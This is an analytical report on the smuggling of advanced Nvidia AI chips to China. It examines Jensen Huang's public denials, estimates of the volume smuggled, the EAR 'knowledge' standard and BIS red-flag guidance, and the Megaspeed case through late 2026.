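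But Huang said that there was no evidence, not that it was unproven or that Nvidia had not confirmed it. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that when Warren confronted Huang with the denials, he answered, "It was not a lie", and added that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. A false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it, and nothing public proves that Huang disbelieved his. But his answer concerned only one customer, while the denial had covered "any" diversion. Even if he was right about Megaspeed, he had no good basis for the broader claim.

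### Estimates of the volume

Court cases reveal only the smuggling that investigators discover. Estimates of the total are larger and much less certain.

The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. They found that a server with eight B200s sold for roughly $489,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. The newspaper reported no sign that Nvidia was involved.

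Adding this estimate to the $510 million in the Supermicro indictment could count some machines twice, because the alleged shipments fall within the same three months. The two figures still support each other, since the newspaper published its estimate eight months before prosecutors revealed their case.

In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion to $4.2 billion. The median is best quoted with the range, which is wide because so little of the smuggling can be observed directly.

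The Supermicro case provides a rough check on the think tank's estimates. At the same server prices, $510 million equals about 8,000 to 14,000 chips, and $2.5 billion equals about 40,000 to 67,000. If the charges are accurate, one group could move about as many chips in a few weeks as the think tank's lowest estimate for all of 2024. That estimate therefore looks too low for 2025, though this does not establish how many chips were smuggled in 2024. If the median estimate is about right, smugglers took more chips to China in 2024 than Nvidia has probably delivered there under the H200 licences.

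Culper Research makes a far larger claim, that China drove over 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue. Culper is a short seller, so it profits if its report alarms investors and the share price falls, which is a reason to check the claim but not to dismiss it.

Nvidia's compute revenue was about $43 billion in the quarter to October 2025. Culper's 20% of that would be $8.6 billion, more than eight times what the Financial Times found over a similar length of time. The gap is less surprising if Culper's figure covers all Chinese demand, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia adds to Nvidia's sales even if the chips never leave the country. Culper's percentage is therefore not an estimate of smuggling.

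Nvidia's public position is almost the reverse of Culper's. Huang has said that the company's share of the Chinese market "dropped to zero". That statement concerns Nvidia's direct business in China, so it does not show how much Chinese demand reaches the company through other countries. Nvidia's sales by country also show little about this, because buyers are often invoiced in one country and install the machines in another. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there.

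### Did the denials affect licensing?

On 23 March 2026, four days after the Supermicro arrests, Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they asked him to pause and review all active licences for sending advanced Nvidia chips to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They also asked him to determine whether statements by Nvidia's leaders about diversion had been "materially false or misleading", and whether they had influenced licensing decisions.

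The senators argued that public reporting had already contradicted Huang's remarks when he made them in May 2025. Their best example was the Singapore investigation. They also cited a rise of more than 3,000% in Malaysia's imports of graphics processors, but a boom in lawful data centres could account for much of that. Their third example, a Wall Street Journal report on Chinese engineers who took hard drives to Malaysia, is weaker still. The engineers travelled because the chips were in Malaysia, which suggests remote computing rather than diversion to China. The Journal also appears to have published the story in June, after Huang had spoken.

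It is harder to show that Huang's denial influenced licensing than that it was wrong. The administration had already decided to scrap the AI Diffusion Rule when he spoke to Bloomberg, so his remark cannot have caused that decision. By the time Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, BIS had helped to investigate both the Florida and Texas cases, and Hsu had pleaded guilty, so Commerce officials had better information about smuggling than Huang's interview. The denial could more plausibly have influenced the July 2025 assurance on H20 licences, which came two months later and before any of these cases became public. But officials mostly justified selling to China as a way to keep Chinese developers on American technology.

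Nvidia's private statements to the government matter more than its public ones. The EAR prohibit false or misleading statements to BIS in connection with a licence application, and the "low" diversion ratings were in the applications. To show that the ratings misled BIS, an investigator would need to know who chose them, what that person knew, and whether officials relied on them. A "low" rating could also be honest if it concerned only the buyer in that application, even while smuggling was common elsewhere.

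The senators also doubted that Nvidia could enforce conditions on buyers in China if it could not stop customers elsewhere from diverting chips there. The risks differ, because a licensed chip is meant to go to China and the danger is that the wrong organisation there will use it. But Nvidia has to rely on buyers' declarations in both cases, so the senators had reason to ask how it checks them.

Warren returned to the subject on 1 June, in a letter to Teter and to Brooke Seawell, who chairs the audit committee of Nvidia's board. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026), she questioned the accuracy of the denials and asked for answers by 18 June. She also argued that the smuggling cases undermined Huang's "zero" claim about the Chinese market. That is less convincing if he meant Nvidia's own sales, since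 a smuggled server counts as a sale to the company that first bought the chips. She made a stronger point about the board, which had shown no public sign of examining Nvidia's customer checks after the indictments.

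## What Nvidia must know about its buyers

Nvidia cannot track every chip to its final owner, and the EAR do not require it to. Its liability for what a buyer does with a chip depends mostly on what Nvidia knew. The EAR's definition of knowledge covers more than the belief Huang described to the Senate.

### The legal test

A company that ships a chip without a required licence can violate the EAR without knowing it, even if the buyer lied to it. BIS forbids any transaction contrary to the EAR, and the prohibition has no knowledge requirement.

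Nvidia is often not the exporter, though. When a server maker ships the machine, the government would have to argue that Nvidia helped it break the rules. BIS prohibits "causing, aiding, or abetting" a violation, and a company may not go ahead with a deal when it knows that a violation has happened or is about to happen.

BIS defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that a person disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning more. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog, this standard has been in the EAR since 1996, and US anti-bribery law applies the same standard to companies that pay bribes through agents. In both fields, a company profits from what an intermediary does and has an incentive not to ask about it.

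BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* contains its "Know Your Customer" guidance, the standard advice for sellers. If nothing about a transaction looks abnormal, the seller can rely on what the buyer says and has no general duty to verify it. If there is a red flag, the seller has to inquire. If it cannot explain the red flag, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge. Sellers must not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing where the goods are going. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

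This gives Nvidia a fair defence in ordinary cases. Reading that smugglers operate in Malaysia does not amount to knowledge about a particular Malaysian buyer. But Nvidia's distance from the end user is not a complete excuse, because BIS also treats an order as a red flag if the ultimate owner or user is uncertain. It says sellers of advanced computing items would typically have that information.

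BIS added advice on AI chips on 13 May 2025, in response to "diversion schemes that BIS has identified". Four days later, Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion. The new red flags in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) include these:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The seller does not know where the customer will install the machines, or cannot find out whether its ultimate parent is in China.
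- The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run them.
- A company that rents out computing cannot confirm that its users have their head offices outside China.

BIS also advised suppliers to check when a new customer was incorporated, and to visit the data centre or use an independent auditor. Many honest companies would raise a red flag for being incorporated after the controls began, since the AI boom started at about the same time. The seller could still supply them once it was satisfied with the answers.

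### Belief and knowledge

Huang assured the Senate only that Nvidia had not sold to customers it "believed" were diverting chips or would divert them. The table shows how his wording and the EAR's apply to some hypothetical sales of restricted chips.

| Situation | Could Huang's assurance still be true? | Could Nvidia have "knowledge"? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia believes the buyer is diverting chips and sells anyway | No | Yes |
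| Nvidia sees a high probability of diversion but has reached no firm view | Yes | Yes |
| Staff avoid asking about a suspicious buyer | Yes | Yes |
| A salesperson knows of a plan to divert, but no senior manager does | Arguably | Yes |
| Nvidia supplies an honest server maker, knowing that the server maker's customer will divert the machines | Yes | Yes |
| The buyer lies convincingly and nothing looks abnormal | Yes | No |

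In several of these cases, Huang could be telling the truth while his company broke the law. He may have said "believed" only because he was describing his own state of mind. But to judge whether Nvidia complied, senators need to know what red flags its staff saw and what they did about them.

### Promises down the chain

BIS's May 2025 guidance describes how a supplier can extend these duties beyond the first sale. The supplier can ask its customer to name the end user, or the next buyer if the customer plans to resell. It can also ask the customer to promise to comply with the EAR and pass the same obligations on to its own customers. These are recommendations, but a customer's refusal to sign may be a red flag.

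Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker, similarly requires buyers to promise in writing not to divert its servers, and tells them they cannot rent the computing power to Chinese-backed entities, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte can stop supplying a buyer that breaks this promise, but the promise binds only the company that makes it, so every resale needs a new one.

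Nvidia has commercial leverage over server makers and cloud partners, which need its chips and benefit from its endorsement, but it has been slow to withdraw that endorsement. In her June 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren pointed out that Nvidia still listed Supermicro in its partner network after prosecutors charged the company's co-founder. Nvidia has a case for keeping Supermicro, which is not a defendant. Megaspeed's status is harder to explain, because it was still an official cloud partner in November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company.

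### Megaspeed up to the ban

Megaspeed, which rents out computing on Nvidia chips, is the best public test of how Nvidia checks its buyers. It drew particular scrutiny because Jensen Huang admitted a relationship with its former chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials reportedly believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset, but China denies this.

Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023 and that Nvidia gave it a stamp of approval within four days. Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. BIS has long treated "little or no business background" as a red flag, and four days is very little time to investigate a new company's owners and plans. Nvidia may have checked further before it supplied any chips.

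The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Huang told the Senate that he learned of a US investigation that year. A government inquiry into whether a customer is smuggling is surely a red flag. It obliged Nvidia to find out more, but did not by itself oblige the company to stop selling.

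In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang.

Jensen Huang told the Senate why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found nothing to support the claims of diversion. But some equipment was still in boxes, and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. Huang said he learned of the decision later and could not recall when. He also did not know when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department.

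If this account is accurate, Nvidia handled the boxes as BIS advises, by stopping sales when it could not resolve a red flag. Its earlier conduct is harder to defend, because it did not impose the ban until at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation. If its staff had inspected the sites in 2024 and found the machines running, Nvidia had some basis for continuing to sell. If nobody checked until investigators asked for records, the company failed to examine an obvious red flag.

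### After the ban

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had accounted for all of Megaspeed's hardware. It also said that US officials, when asked, had not required it to drop Megaspeed as a customer. Stanciuc (2026) recounts these statements and Bloomberg's later findings in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

Both statements could be literally true. The government may not have required a ban that Nvidia had already imposed, and Nvidia's staff may have seen inside the boxes by then. But anyone reading the second would have thought Nvidia was still willing to sell to Megaspeed, although Nvidia now says it had already been refusing to for five months. The first statement also soon needed qualifying. In December Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips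 were there.

According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell model, in November 2025, worth about $787 million in total. That is about $45,000 a chip, and enough to fill more than 240 racks of 72 chips each. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments in June and that the ban still applies, although Commerce has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components.

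Spare parts seem unlikely to explain an import of this size. Old stock is unlikely too, because GB300 systems only began reaching customers in the summer of 2025. A server maker or reseller may have filled the order. If so, the ban stopped Nvidia's direct sales but didn't cut off Megaspeed's supply.

The import could still have been lawful, since a company in Malaysia with no Chinese parent did not generally need a licence at the time. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because of a doubt it could not resolve. If Nvidia's staff knew that chips they were supplying to a server maker would go to Megaspeed, they would have needed a good reason to think the doubt no longer mattered.

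Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, and that the count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia may not have had full information about its partners' sales, or it may have answered carelessly. The error does not mean that 50,000 chips went to China. But if Nvidia used the same count for its own inventory checks, it could not have known that all the chips were in place.

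The site visits are also disputed. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the discrepancy.

There are two explanations for the ban. About three months before Bloomberg's November 2026 report, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. But the New York Times investigation of Megaspeed that Warren cites came out in October 2025, four months after the ban. Huang's story about the boxes fits the dates better, though Teter may have meant a later decision.

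Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its graphics processors. This does not directly contradict Huang, since Megaspeed could have cooperated with government inspectors while keeping Nvidia's staff away from some boxes. The census could resolve much of the uncertainty if it accounts for every chip by serial number.

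On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. BIS will now refuse licences for exports to the company by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the agency did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred.

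### The rack in Shanghai

Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg used serial numbers in Chinese documents to identify a Gigabyte system with 72 of the chips. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) names the Chinese company that pledged the rack as Shuoyao, which calls its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Days earlier, Reuters had reported that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to secure financing, and that much of the equipment was at the same site, according to Chinese records.

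Accounts differ on how firmly Gigabyte has identified the machine. TechSpot reports that the company matched the serial numbers to a server it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), an AFP story, reports that Gigabyte was still investigating whether it was the same rack. Gigabyte has not named the customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed buys from it.

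The rack is a Grace Blackwell system, a type Jensen Huang had said was too heavy to carry off in a backpack. If the serial numbers match, the find is strong evidence that someone diverted one. It is weaker evidence against Megaspeed. The date and country fit Megaspeed's GB300 imports, but another Malaysian company could have bought the rack, and Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left in August 2025, before the sale.

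### The dispute over the investigation

In August 2025 Teter emailed the BIS agents investigating Megaspeed to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the New York Times report of these events. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following procedure strictly, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought the contact breached procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

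The two departments responded with their joint statement on 17 November 2026, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting. They said the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation of Megaspeed after the June 2025 inspection. They did not mention Teter's emails or a pause.

In both versions, the case passed from Commerce to Justice, and they differ mainly over why. Prosecutors may take over a case for ordinary reasons when it becomes a criminal matter. But the departments were defending their own conduct, and they did not explain the emails. The Times report is good evidence that Nvidia's lawyer used a senior official's name to approach agents investigating a customer, but much weaker evidence that this ended the Commerce inquiry. Kessler's reported reply suggests he did not want special treatment for Nvidia.

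Nvidia seems to be in little immediate danger of prosecution. On 6 December Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime, and that Nvidia had helped with investigations of other companies, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). He added that people at Nvidia could face charges if new evidence emerged.

It is unclear how closely the Justice Department has examined Nvidia, which matters because a lack of evidence means much more if investigators have looked for it. EconoTimes' *Blanche Says Nvidia Employees Could Face Charges if New Evidence Emerges* (2026) reports that the company is outside the current inquiry, while Stanciuc's *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia 'because of who they are', not crimes* (2026) reports that the department is investigating it. President Trump said in November that the department "did a pretty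 good investigation" and felt that Huang was exonerated.

Blanche was also speaking only about crimes, so his statement does not settle whether Nvidia met its duties under the EAR. A criminal conviction under the export laws requires proof of a wilful violation, but BIS can impose civil penalties without that proof. The Senate Banking Committee is still pursuing the matter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December, and Huang has 30 days to answer written questions.

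### Nvidia's remedies

In June Warren asked whether Nvidia's audit committee had, since the Supermicro indictment, reviewed the company's customer checks and its monitoring of chips after sale, and whether it had commissioned an independent evaluation, for instance by outside auditors. By December Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang told the Senate that the chief security officer would now report directly to him.

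These changes address a weakness. BIS advises companies to ensure that responsible senior officials can evaluate what employees know about a transaction. In the Megaspeed case, Huang learned only afterwards that his company had cut off its largest customer in Southeast Asia. The new posts should help, provided the people in them can stop a sale even if the sales staff object. Huang's list of changes did not include the independent evaluation Warren had asked about.

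Fleet Intelligence could give Nvidia evidence that does not depend on a buyer's word, but it could also increase the company's legal duties. A seller that sees no red flags can generally rely on its customer, but Nvidia would have to look into a suspicious report from its own software.

Monitoring installed chips would have been little help with the boxes at Megaspeed's site, because a chip in a box is not running. Data from a chip also cannot establish on its own who owns the company renting it. A smuggler might keep a machine offline or remove the monitoring software, so how well monitoring works depends largely on whether customers have to run the software. Huang did not address this in his written statement.

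Compulsory monitoring would probably catch more smugglers, but it would also revive the 2025 dispute over alleged backdoors in the H20. China's internet regulator linked that dispute to a proposal in Congress for compulsory tracking. Voluntary software is easier to reconcile with Nvidia's denial of any backdoor, but smugglers are the customers least likely to install it.
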